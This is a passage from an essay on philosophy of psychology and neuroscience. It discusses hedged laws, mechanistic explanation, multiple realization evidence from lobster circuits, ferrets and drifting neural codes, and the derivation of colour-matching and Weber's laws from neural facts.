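Hedged laws also threaten Davidson's argument that mental events are physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that his arguments for the second principle show at most that causes need laws, not that the laws must be strict. If hedged laws are enough, a law linking decisions to actions could cover the officer's decision without describing it physically. The decision may still be a physical event, but Davidson's argument would not show that it is.

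The point about rationality still stands. Anyone who ascribes beliefs has to consider whether they make sense together, while a neuroscientist can explain why a neuron fired without asking whether it was reasonable. If Davidson is right about this, neuroscientists cannot take over the study of belief and desire. But he also thinks there are no exact laws of belief and desire for psychologists to find.

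### Whether it matters that a decision is a decision

The newsworthy explosion also suggests an objection to Davidson. The explosion destroyed the bridge, but its newsworthiness played no part in that. If the strict law covers the officer's decision only under a physical description, then perhaps the fact that it was a decision to attack played no part in its effects either. This objection is close to Kim's exclusion argument, but it arises from Davidson's own principles.

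Davidson held that causes are events, and that an event has the same effects however we describe it. This is consistent, but it applies equally to the newsworthy explosion, so it does not explain why decisions matter in a way that newsworthiness doesn't. Davidson needs decisions to matter because he argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it causes it. A man who moves his hand may want to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to someone, but move it for only one of these reasons. We explain the movement by saying what he wanted, and this would be a strange explanation if what he wanted made no difference.

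Davidson has a better defence, which is that the objection applies to more than mental properties. If only properties mentioned in strict laws can make a difference, then it makes no difference that a cell is a neuron or that a device is a bomb. Anyone who thinks that neurons move muscles has to accept that properties in hedged laws can make a difference, and so mental properties can too. We can test whether they do by asking what would have happened without them, as List and Menzies did for the monkey's intention. But this defence makes strict laws less important than Davidson's second principle requires.

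### Other things being equal

Both sciences therefore depend on hedged laws. A standard complaint is that a law such as "Other things being equal, the smell of coffee makes her think of breakfast" may mean only that the smell does this except when it doesn't, which can't be refuted and doesn't explain anything.

A hedge is empty if our only evidence that something interfered is that the woman did not think of breakfast, because then we are just excusing the law. But if we say that running for a train took up her attention, we can test that claim. We could give volunteers difficult sums to do while the smell of coffee drifts in, and see whether they think of breakfast less often than volunteers with nothing to do. If they do, the exception supports our account of how the smell works. We need evidence of the interference that is independent of the failure, but we don't need a complete list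 of everything that could interfere.

Psychologists can explain some exceptions to their generalizations in their own terms, such as those involving attention, but for others, such as those caused by a stroke, they have to go outside psychology. Davidson thought that a generalization can be made exact in its own terms only if those terms come from a theory that covers everything relevant, which psychology does not.

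Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, connect hedged laws with mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activity produces something. If it runs without interference, it may behave regularly enough for a hedged law to describe it. For example, the hour hand of a clock goes round once every twelve hours, other things being equal. Someone who knows how the clock works can say what "other things" covers, such as a wound spring and no sand in the gears. This knowledge gives the hedge some content and explains why the law holds.

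### The McGurk effect

Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), argues that psychological laws are mostly things to be explained, which is why psychologists call so many of them "effects". In the McGurk effect, someone is played one consonant while watching a mouth form another, and what she hears shifts towards the one she sees. Telling her that this was the McGurk effect wouldn't explain why it happened, because that is just the name for what happened. Cummins compares this answer to Molière's joke about doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

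He finds the same thing in physics. Johann Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen emits:

$$\lambda = 3645.6 \times \frac{n^2}{n^2-4}$$

Here $n$ is any whole number above 2, and the wavelength $\lambda$ is in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. For $n = 3$ the formula gives about 6562, which is red light, and hydrogen does emit light at that wavelength. This confirms the formula, but nobody thinks the formula explains why hydrogen emits light of that colour. Cummins adds that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and that we can explain why a falling leaf swirls even though we could never predict its path.

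He goes too far when he concludes that no law explains why anything happens. Someone who mishears a word in a badly dubbed film can learn from the McGurk effect that she misheard it because she saw the actor's lips, and that she would probably have heard it correctly with her eyes shut. The law identifies what her mistake depended on, even though it does not explain how her brain combines sight and sound.

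Cummins thinks that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as the capacity to see depth or learn a language, and that effects are useful as evidence of how a capacity works. He imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in schools, and the other adds the same number over and over. Both give the right answers, but the second takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, and the first does not. Someone who saw only the answers and the times could tell which machine was which.

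This example has more in common with the derivation of laws than Cummins suggests. If each addition takes time $t$, the second machine needs about

$$T = mt$$

to multiply a number by $m$, so doubling $m$ doubles the time. We have deduced the effect from a description of the machine. Cartwright and her colleagues make a similar point against many mechanists, arguing that the standard way of explaining a hedged law by a mechanism is still a way of explaining it by laws. What Cummins changes is which premises do most of the work. Nagel emphasised the basic laws, and Cummins emphasises how the system is organized. Mill had already said that Kepler's laws depend on both.

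Cummins explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. A cook's ability to bake a cake, for example, breaks down into abilities to measure, mix and so on. These are still abilities of the whole cook, so we learn nothing about her neurons from the analysis. But Cummins says the analysis must eventually reach abilities we can explain by her physical structure, because otherwise we would have no reason to think we had found how she does it. On his view, psychologists can begin the explanation on their own, but they need neuroscientists to help finish it.

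### Sketches of mechanisms

Psychologists often present a theory as a diagram of boxes and arrows, where each box stands for a step such as "store" or "compare". Daniel Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011) quotes Carl Craver's claim in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that such a diagram does not explain anything unless the boxes and arrows correspond to real parts and their activities. Otherwise, on Craver's view, it only redescribes what the system does or shows one way it might work.

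Piccinini and Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), conclude that analyses like Cummins's are sketches of mechanisms. A sketch leaves out some of the mechanism's structure, and it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once scientists fill this in. Research on CREB could serve as an example, since psychologists had proposed a process called "consolidation" and neuroscientists began to find out how it works.

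In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short statement of the argument, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation is not "distinct and autonomous" from neuroscientific explanation. Unlike Bickle, who holds that the molecular pathway is enough, Piccinini and Craver keep the psychologist's account in the finished explanation, alongside the cells and molecules. Psychologists would still have plenty to do, but they would be working on the same explanation as neuroscientists.

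David Kaplan and Craver stated the requirement more exactly in 2011, calling it model-to-mechanism mapping. For a model to explain something, it must meet two conditions:

- Its variables correspond to the parts of the mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organization.
- The dependencies among its variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

Jeffress's model of the barn owl does well by this standard, because its main parts largely match parts of the owl's brain. The mechanists also share much with Nagel here, since each correspondence they require between a variable and a part is in effect a bridge principle, though it may hold for only one kind of brain.

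Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply a later version of the requirement to language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text. If such a network learns grammar without innate rules of grammar, that counts against the claim that grammar cannot be learned without them, even if the network is nothing like a brain. To explain how people use language, however, the network would need to receive the same type of input as people, behave broadly like them, and have inner workings that correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of detail. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current models do not meet these conditions.

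Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, object that any mapping depends on an observer, who has to decide where the mechanism ends and which physical differences count as different states. They are mainly concerned with consciousness, and their objection is weaker when we want to explain behaviour. An anatomist has to decide where the arm ends and the shoulder begins, but her decision does not affect whether cutting a certain nerve paralyses the hand.

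### Links of infinite speed

Weiskopf replies to the mechanists that some psychological models explain without mapping onto parts of the brain. One of his examples is JIM, John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of how people recognise objects. JIM represents each object as an arrangement of simple solids, such as cylinders and blocks. Its first layer represents edges, later layers compute the shape, size and position of each solid, and the seventh gives the object's most likely identity.

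The model has to keep track of which features belong together. If a mug is standing beside a brick, "curved" has to go with the mug. JIM does this by making units that represent features of the same solid fire at the same moment. Connections called Fast Enabling Links keep these units in step. Hummel and Biederman assumed that signals travel along these links infinitely fast, and acknowledged that this was false. Weiskopf adds that the brain certainly has no high-speed fibres dedicated to synchronising neurons.

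Even so, JIM behaves like people in several ways. Both recognise an object almost as well when its size or position changes or when it is mirror-reversed, and both do worse when the picture is rotated. Weiskopf concludes that a model can contain a useful fiction and still explain.

The links are not Weiskopf's best example. Distant groups of neurons do sometimes fire together, and he accepts that something causes this. A mechanist can treat the links as a placeholder for that cause and their infinite speed as a simplification, since Hummel and Biederman said the task does not require anything so fast. If we learned that people do not use timing to group features, we would no longer think JIM explained how they recognise mugs, however well its scores matched theirs.

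ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories, gives Weiskopf a stronger case. John Kruschke published it in 1992. It compares each new thing with every example that the person remembers, and similarity falls off with distance much as in Shepard's curve. For things that differ only in colour and shape, the similarity is

$$s = e^{-c(w_1d_1 + w_2d_2)}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences in colour and shape, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the amounts of attention that the person gives to each, and $c$ is a positive number. Suppose that two mushrooms have the same colour but differ by 2 in shape, and that $c = 1$. With equal attention of 0.5 to each, their similarity is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If the person learns that only colour separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and her attention to shape drops to 0.1, it rises to $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82.

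The weight $w_1$ may have no location in the brain. But experimenters can change how much attention people give to colour, by rewarding correct answers or by distracting them, and can detect the change in how people sort things, which things they judge similar and which details they miss. Weiskopf points out that the attention weights therefore pass Craver's own tests for a real part, which include whether it can be manipulated and whether it can be detected in several independent ways.

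A mechanist could answer that a part may be spread across much of the brain, as Stuart Glennan allows. Weiskopf thinks the word "mechanism" would then mean very little. This is partly a dispute about words, but the example shows that a psychologist can have good evidence about causes without knowing which neurons are involved. Kaplan and Craver's requirement is reasonable if anything that passes Craver's tests counts as a part, but it is too strict if every part must have a location.

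If Weiskopf is right, psychology has its own explanations as well as its own methods. Psychologists can also choose between these explanations largely by studying behaviour. For example, they have used behavioural evidence to argue about whether people compare a new mushroom with each one they remember or with an average of them.

### A list of numbers

Aliya Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, argues that whether an explanation should include parts of the brain depends partly on what we want to explain. A full explanation of one person's action covers everything that made a difference to it, including parts of her brain, so Piccinini and Craver are right that a psychologist's account of it is incomplete. But if we want to explain something that people generally do, the steps may be the same in everyone while the parts differ, which is a good reason to leave the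 parts out.

A narrow question may not need the parts either. In 1969 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, showed them one more number and asked whether it had been on the list. They took as long to answer when it had been as when it had not. If they had stopped checking as soon as they found a match, a list of six would have taken an average of

$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6}{6} = 3.5$$

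comparisons when the number was there and six when it was not. Sternberg inferred that people check the whole list every time. This answers the question of why "yes" took as long as "no" without mentioning any neurons.

Rumana thinks the stronger case for a separate kind of explanation comes from the tasks. Whether "yes" is the right answer depends on the list, not on what happens in the participant's head. If a task exists independently of the mechanism that performs it, a psychologist's explanation includes something that even a complete description of the mechanism leaves out. But if a task is just whatever the mechanism does, Piccinini and Craver's conclusion still holds.

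The independent view of tasks is plausible for Sternberg's experiment, because he chose the list and the list settled which answers were correct. It is harder to apply to seeing depth, since nobody set that task. We might follow Marr, who began with the problem that a system solves, and say that the task is to judge how far away things are. Distances exist independently of anyone's brain, but we would still need a reason to think that this part of the brain is for judging them, and part of that reason may come from studying how it works.

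## Whether different nervous systems do the same mental work in different ways

Putnam and Fodor offered little evidence for their premise that creatures with relevantly different nervous systems can share a kind of mental state. Any two people's brains differ in size, shape and the strength of particular connections, but these differences may not matter, just as many differences between two corkscrews have nothing to do with pulling corks. To test the premise, we need to know which differences between nervous systems are relevant to the mental state in question.

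### Corkscrews and watches

Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, think that philosophers argued about multiple realization for decades without making clear what it requires. They propose that things of types A and B are multiple realizers of some kind if they meet four conditions:

- One classification, $S_1$, puts As and Bs in the same kind.
- Another classification, $S_2$, puts them in different kinds.
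- The features that separate them in $S_2$ are among the features that unite them in $S_1$.
- The differences that matter in $S_2$ are distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind in $S_1$.

Suppose two waiter's corkscrews differ only in the colour of their handles. They are not multiple realizers, because colour does not help either of them pull a cork. If one handle is slightly longer, the difference does affect how the corkscrew works, because the handle is a lever. But we expect small differences in length among corkscrews of one kind.

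Godman explains in her review of *The Multiple Realization Book* that mechanical and quartz watches pass the test. A mechanical watch uses a wound spring for power and an escapement to regulate it, while a quartz watch uses a battery and a vibrating crystal. These parts make each watch a timekeeper, and a watchmaker would also cite them to tell the two types apart.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro accept at least one natural case of multiple realization, the compound eyes of insects and the camera-like eyes of mammals. They also leave room for mental cases. In *On Multiple Realization*, a 2017 post for the Blog of the APA, they expect that some psychological kinds will turn out identical to neural kinds and others will not.

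Shapiro argued in 2000 that even a real case of multiple realization would be of little help to psychology. Two realizers that share most of the properties relevant to their job are not really different, he argued, while two that share few of them will have few laws in common, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. Watches are a counterexample. A navigator can work out a ship's longitude with any accurate watch, and the rules for doing so are neither dull nor dependent on the watch's mechanism. Whether psychology has laws like this is an empirical question.

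### Hunger in close-up

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realization looks common because philosophers describe minds in less detail than they describe brains. Their 1997 conference version uses Putnam's example of hunger. We can call an octopus and a human hungry because both look for food. This description ignores what they eat and how they look for it, while the claim that their brains differ depends on much smaller details.

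Much of the apparent mismatch between minds and brains disappears if we describe both at the same level of detail. We may find one type of mental state and one type of brain activity when we describe them coarsely, and we find differences on both sides when we describe them finely. Bechtel and Mundale add that it makes little sense to ask whether two states are the same without saying for what purpose. An ecologist counting predators may need only one category of hunger, while someone studying how animals choose their prey will need several.

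This explains why a list of anatomical differences proves so little, but it is hard to say what makes a psychological category and a biological one equally coarse. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the Brains blog, points out that we can easily arrange psychological categories from coarse to fine, as with vision, colour vision and three-colour vision. It isn't obvious what the matching series for the biological parts would be.

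The objection also risks becoming impossible to refute. If we are free to redescribe the brain until it matches the mind, we will always find a match. Mill's argument against the phrenologists implies that such a match is evidence only if the classification of the brain has independent support or predicts something new.

### Maps of monkey and human brains

Bechtel and Mundale's best evidence comes from brain mapping. In 1909 the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published a map that divided the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 47 areas according to their cells and layers. He compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Because he based his borders on anatomy, his map meets Mill's demand for independence fairly well.

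Later researchers often relied on function as well. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey, mostly by their connections and by how they represent the field of view. Researchers use such maps to study human vision, which assumes that monkeys and people see by related means. *Comparative mapping of higher visual areas in monkeys and humans* (Orban, Van Essen and Vanduffel, 2004) reports that humans share the monkey's early visual areas V1, V2 and V3, and the motion area MT.

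The correspondence is less exact elsewhere. *Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (1999) compared the front of the brain in monkeys and humans, and found that only part of what anatomists had labelled area 46 in the monkey has the same characteristics as human area 46. This counts slightly in favour of brain mapping, because it shows that anatomists can discover when a supposed match is wrong.

Bechtel and Mundale also appeal to brain imaging. The signals are weak, so researchers average them over several people. If each person used different brain areas for the same task, they argue, little signal would remain after averaging. But an average can hide a minority who do the task differently. Carrie Figdor pointed out in 2010 that imaging studies often show activity in different areas in different people, or in one person on different attempts.

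A more serious objection is that monkeys and humans inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we should expect those areas to work alike. Sungsu Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, argues that such inherited traits are the wrong evidence and that we should look at traits that evolved separately. Similarly, comparing Spanish with Portuguese would reveal little about whether all languages form plurals in the same way, because both descend from Latin.

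The maps therefore show roughly one mechanism with variations, at least for early vision in monkeys and humans, but they provide no evidence about the octopus. The similarity between monkeys and humans helps anyone who wants to derive laws of human vision partly from experiments on monkeys.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Other evidence suggests that even animals of the same species may differ importantly. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small group of neurons that produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. The neurons fire in a fixed order, starting with a pacemaker group that inhibits the others. As the inhibition wears off, the others rebound into activity, first a neuron called LP and then a set called PY.

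The researchers built a simplified computer model with one cell for each of the three groups and seven connections between them. They tried several versions of each cell and several strengths for each connection, from zero, which means no connection, to strong enough almost to fix the receiving cell's voltage. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the connections had five possible strengths, and the other three had six. They simulated every combination:

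$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times (5^4 \times 6^3) = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

Of these circuits, 4,047,375, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. A stricter test compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasted. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

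The successful circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven connections occurred at every strength the researchers had tried. The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which exceeded a strength of 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits. This connection is also weak in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10 per cent on all 15 features, most connections varied over the full range of strengths.

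These were models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether searching a database of models can tell us how real circuits are built. The working models show a range of possible circuits, and lobsters might use only a small part of it. However, Prinz and her colleagues also cite measurements showing that currents in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between real animals.

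Most of this variation is like the difference between corkscrews with longer and shorter handles. The circuits have the same types of cell and differ mainly in strength. But each of the six freely varying connections was missing from some successful circuits, and a circuit without feedback to its pacemaker may well be a different mechanism. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that Polger and Shapiro's conditions would probably exclude many cases in which living systems keep working despite changes in their parts, even though this robustness is an important fact about their organization.

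Neuroscientists can derive the rhythm, as Prinz and her colleagues did hundreds of thousands of times in simulations. Each simulation started from equations for cells and connections and ended with a pattern of firing. But the results rule out a simple bridge principle that gives one correct strength for each connection.

They also show why averages can mislead. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a circuit works only if the strength $x$ of a connection and the excitability $y$ of a cell satisfy

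$$xy = 12$$

One lobster has a working circuit with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, and another has one with $x = 6$ and $y = 2$. Averaging the two gives $x = y = 4$, which does not work, because $4 \times 4$ is 16 rather than 12. The equation $xy = 12$ still describes in neural terms what the working circuits share. Prinz and her colleagues also conclude that the rhythm depends on how the values combine. Finding such a relation is harder than measuring each part separately, but the relation gives a neuroscientist a general premise for a derivation.

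Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions may also behave differently in unusual ones. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how disturbing a circuit, for example by injecting current, can reveal hidden differences. A neuroscientist who knew these differences could predict which animal's rhythm would fail first. This would make it possible to list some of the conditions that a hedged law covers with the phrase "other things being equal".

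The pyloric rhythm shows that nervous systems can produce the same output from many different settings, but it is still only indirect evidence about mental work, because the output is a motor pattern in a stomach.

### Ferrets with rerouted eyes

An experiment on ferrets is more relevant to mental life. Signals from the eyes normally pass through one part of the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the visual cortex. Researchers altered the brains of newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes.

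In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had trained such ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. They then showed the ferrets lights in a part of the visual field that only the rerouted pathway covered. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also use this pathway to tell striped patterns apart, though they could not make out stripes as fine as a normal ferret can.

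The ferrets' auditory cortex appears to do the same mental work as visual cortex. But Polger (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Multiple Realizability*, reports that sceptics point to anatomical features it had developed that are typical of visual cortex. If so, the ferrets had something like the usual mechanism in an unusual place. This looks like an example of the convergence that Block described.

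Polger and Shapiro also argue that the rerouted ferrets do not share the normal visual capacity, because their vision is worse. Godman thinks that requiring identical performance is too demanding. Psychologists treat working memory as one kind even though some people remember more than others. She is right, since short-sighted people can still see. The argument from anatomy is better because it does not depend on how well the ferrets see.

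The experiment refutes bridge principles that tie seeing to a brain location, such as the claim that a ferret sees only when its visual cortex is active. A neuroscientist could still say that a ferret sees when cortex with a certain organization receives signals from its eyes, and try to derive the laws of ferret vision from that. The derivation would be more complicated because she would have to describe a circuit instead of a location.

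### Neural codes that drift

The neural side of a bridge principle may also change within a single animal. The set of neurons that responds to something can gradually change even though the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call "representational drift". In a 2017 study, Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues followed neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for about a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual maze and continued to do it well.

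The link between a neuron's activity and the animal's place in the maze was mostly stable within a day but changed a great deal over weeks. A neuron active at one point in the maze might later fall silent or become active somewhere else. Yet the statistical properties of the population as a whole stayed similar from day to day.

In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues found a milder form of drift in the hippocampus. Each day a different set of cells responded as mice explored a familiar place, and any two days' sets overlapped by only about 15 to 25 per cent. But the cells that responded on both days responded to the same locations. A researcher who knew those locations could therefore still use these cells to tell where a mouse was.

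Drift poses a problem for the coffee derivation. Suppose that state A consists of activity in certain cells when the woman smells coffee in March, and that by May other cells respond to the smell. The bridge principle that was true in March is false in May, though the smell still makes her think of breakfast. In 1993, Terence Horgan had raised the possibility that even one person's mental states have many different realizers.

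Whether this is a new mechanism depends on what changes along with the cells. Suppose that a cell further along adds up signals from two neurons, multiplying each by the strength of its connection. In March the neurons' activity is $(1, 0)$ and the strengths are $(5, 0)$. In May the activity is $(0, 1)$ and the strengths are $(0, 5)$. Then the cell receives

$$1 \times 5 + 0 \times 0 = 0 \times 0 + 1 \times 5 = 5$$

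in both months. The figures are invented, but they show how everything we measure in single neurons could change while the mechanism stays the same. A neuroscientist could then write a lasting bridge principle about the relation between activity and connections.

Researchers have not established that real brains compensate in this way. The connections might adjust, or the drift might mostly affect activity that makes no difference to later cells. Behaviour may also be less stable than it looks, because a mouse's maze score is a coarse measure. Bechtel and Mundale would have us check whether the mouse also hesitates in the same places and makes the same mistakes. So far, drift shows that a list of particular cells is a poor bridge principle. Drift would block a derivation only if no neural relation lasted as long as the psychological law.

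### Bees and people

None of these experiments compares animals whose mental capacities evolved separately, but memory may offer such a comparison. Polger mentions that people form memories with the hippocampus, while bees use structures called mushroom bodies, which are built very differently from the hippocampus.

Bickle looks for the common mechanism at the molecular level. The molecular pathway that includes CREB helps make memories last in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. He argues that evolution rarely alters such molecules in important ways, because cells depend on them for so much else. Ken Aizawa replies that the proteins, and the DNA that codes for them, differ between species. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* argues that any claim about multiple realization is relative to a particular level. Memory in bees and people could, for example, have much the same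 molecular mechanism but different circuits.

Independent evolution does not guarantee different circuits either. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* argues that consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, and that constraints limited how it could do so. That would fit Block's expectation that few arrangements can do the same mental work. But showing that an octopus is conscious is even harder than showing that it remembers.

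Researchers would have to compare behaviour as closely as circuits to settle this question for one psychological law. Suppose they found that bees and people forget at the same rate relative to how long they trained, benefit equally from rests between lessons, and make the same mistakes when they learn two similar things. Suppose they also found that people forget because memories compete, while bees forget because individual connections weaken. Stopping the competition should then greatly reduce forgetting in people but not affect it in bees. This would meet all four of Polger and Shapiro's conditions, and Bechtel and Mundale could not object that the two species seem alike only because their minds were described too coarsely.

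If more careful measurements consistently showed that the two rates of forgetting differed, the premise would be false for this law. If the rates still matched, neuroscientists would need one derivation for people and another for bees, unless they found a neural description that covered both competition and weakening.

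## Psychological laws that have been traced to neural facts

The law describing when two lights look the same is probably the closest anyone has come to fully deriving a psychological law from neural facts. People had worked it out from their own colour judgments long before anyone could measure the cells in the eye that explain it. Nobody has yet derived the rate at which bees or people forget.

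### Two lights that look the same

In a colour-matching experiment, a woman looks at a disc split in half. The experimenter shines yellow light on one half, and she adjusts a mixture of red and green light on the other until the two halves look identical to her. The lights are still physically different.

In 1853 the German mathematician Hermann Grassmann set out rules for color matching. One rule is that two matching lights still match after someone adds the same third light to both. This is a psychological law because it concerns only what looks the same to people.

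The explanation begins with the cones, the cells at the back of the eye that respond to light in daytime. Most people have three types, L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. A cone cannot signal which wavelength it has absorbed. A weak light at a wavelength that it absorbs well affects it just as much as a stronger light at a wavelength that it absorbs badly. So a light's whole effect on the L cones comes down to one number:

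$$L = \sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\, l(\lambda)$$

Here $E(\lambda)$ is the light's energy at wavelength $\lambda$, and $l(\lambda)$ is the L cones' sensitivity to that wavelength. The M and S cones each have a similar sum with their own sensitivities.

Suppose that one unit of each light has these effects (the figures are invented):

| Light | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Red | 2 | 1 | 0 |
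| Yellow | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 6 |

One unit of green with four units of red gives L = 4 + 8 = 12, M = 5 + 4 = 9 and S = 0. Three units of yellow also give 12, 9 and 0, so the two halves match. If the experimenter adds two units of blue to each half, both give 14, 11 and 12, and they still match. Adding any other light to both halves also preserves the match, because it adds the same amounts to each. The cones' electrical responses are not proportional to these sums, but equal sums still produce equal responses.

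This arithmetic is only about cones, so a neuroscientist needs a bridge principle to get from it to what people see. The physiologist Giles Brindley stated one in 1960: if two stimuli produce the same signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person cannot tell them apart. Davida Teller, in *Linking Propositions* (1984), examined premises of this kind and distinguished Brindley's from its converse, that stimuli that look the same produce the same signals.

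The derivation of Grassmann's law needs both. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are lights, it runs as follows:

1. $X$ and $Y$ look the same, so they have the same effect on the cones (the converse premise).
2. If $X$ and $Y$ have the same effect on the cones, so do $X+Z$ and $Y+Z$ (the arithmetic above).
3. So $X+Z$ and $Y+Z$ look the same (Brindley's premise).

Brindley's premise is easy to accept for anyone who thinks the mind depends on the brain. If the brain receives the same signals from both lights, it cannot tell them apart. The converse, that lights which look the same send the brain the same signals, is riskier because the brain may lose a difference that the cones have registered. For example, a light that flickers fast enough looks steady even when cells in the eye are still following the flicker. The converse works well for steady lights because people notice very small differences between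 two halves of a disc.

These premises require much less knowledge than the ones in the coffee example. A neuroscientist can use them without knowing which brain state is the experience of yellow, because they concern only whether two experiences are the same. This helps explain why the derivation succeeded so early. It also means the derivation doesn't address Mill's worry about the sensation of white, since it includes nothing about what any colour looks like.

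The law of colour mixture and the idea of three receptor types both preceded direct measurements of the receptors. Thomas Young suggested in 1802 that the eye has three kinds of receptor, because it could hardly have a separate one for every colour at every point. In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell and Hermann von Helmholtz developed the idea with measurements of colour mixtures. Researchers did not measure the pigments in single human cones until 1964.

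Direct measurements of the cones mattered because colour matches alone cannot settle how sensitive each cone type is. A theory that replaces the eye's L cones with cones whose response is L + M predicts exactly the same matches, because two lights that agree on L and M also agree on L + M and M, and the reverse is true too. In 1987 Denis Baylor, Brian Nunn and Julie Schnapf recorded electrical currents from single cones of macaque monkeys. The sensitivities they found accounted closely for human colour matches, once they allowed for the light that other parts of the eye absorb. This is the kind of agreement that Mill wanted from the phrenologists, because the physiologists had measured the cones without using anybody's colour judgments.

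The derivation also explains cases that Grassmann's law leaves out. A man who has no M cones should accept any match in which L and S agree. Six units of red give L = 12, M = 6 and S = 0, so to him they should match three units of yellow, though most people would see a difference. He should also accept every match that other people make, and people with this kind of colour blindness generally do. Very bright light bleaches the pigment in the cones and changes their sensitivity, so matches can fail. In dim light a fourth kind of receptor, the rod, also contributes. Colour matching therefore obeys a hedged law, and physiologists can say a good deal about when it will fail.

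How a colour looks depends on its surroundings as well as on the light the cones absorb. The same patch of light can look orange in a dark room and brown against a bright background, although the cones under it absorb the same light in both cases. In the nineteenth century Ewald Hering observed that people see reddish yellows and bluish greens but no reddish greens. Neuroscientists later found cells in monkeys that compare the responses of different cones, which seemed to explain this. But the colours that best separate these cells are not the pure red, green, yellow and blue that people pick out, and nobody can yet deduce from the cells' responses which wavelength a person will call pure yellow.

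### Weber's law and the louder ear

Ernst Weber, a German physiologist, studied how much two things have to differ before a person notices. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 will need a difference of about 10 grams if the lighter weight is 200. The law named after him is

$$\Delta S = kS$$

where $S$ is the size of the stimulus, $\Delta S$ is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect, and $k$ is a constant.

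The law fits many kinds of judgment fairly well. *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered by changing its amplitude* reports how well twenty people could compare the durations of vibrations against their skin. They needed a difference of about 73 milliseconds when the vibration lasted 500 milliseconds, and about 194 when it lasted 1,500. On average, the difference they needed was about 13 per cent of the vibration's duration.

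Gustav Fechner went further and proposed that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. According to *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, Weber's and Fechner's laws together predict that if experimenters plot how often people judge one stimulus to be greater than another against the logarithm of its size, the curve should be equally steep for weak and strong stimuli.

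A nervous system could produce Weber's law in several ways. Neurons might respond in proportion to the logarithm of the stimulus, with a fixed amount of random noise, or in proportion to the stimulus itself, with noise that grows in proportion too. In either case a person would be equally good at telling 100 from 105 and 200 from 210, so no one could tell from her choices alone which account was right.

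José Pardo-Vazquez, Alfonso Renart and colleagues used the speed of choices as well as their accuracy in *The mechanistic foundation of Weber's law* (2019). They trained rats to report which of two sounds, one played to each ear, was louder, and let them answer as soon as they were ready. The researchers kept the ratio between the two sounds the same while making both louder or quieter. As Weber's law requires, the rats' accuracy depended on the ratio and hardly changed with the overall level. But they answered faster when both sounds were louder. Stretching or shrinking time by a single factor turned the distribution of reaction times at one level into the distribution at another.

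A simple model shows how both results could arise. Suppose that a neuron for the right ear fires at random 12 times a second on average, and one for the left ear 8 times. The rat keeps count and chooses whichever side first gets five spikes ahead. Each new spike has a 60 per cent chance of coming from the right, and the rat will choose the right with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+(0.4/0.6)^5} \approx 0.88$$

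If both sounds get louder and the rates double to 24 and 16, each spike still has a 60 per cent chance of coming from the right. The rat is correct just as often, but the spikes arrive twice as fast, so it decides in half the time. For this to hold at every sound level, a given ratio between sounds must always produce the same ratio between firing rates.

*Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* reports that, under certain assumptions, the regularity in reaction times implies that firing grows as a power of the stimulus, that its variance grows in proportion to its mean, and that the animal adds up the evidence without losing any. An earlier theory of decision-making had predicted that reaction times would rescale in this way. The paper itself gives a rival account based on global inhibition, in which the alternatives suppress one another through a shared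 source.

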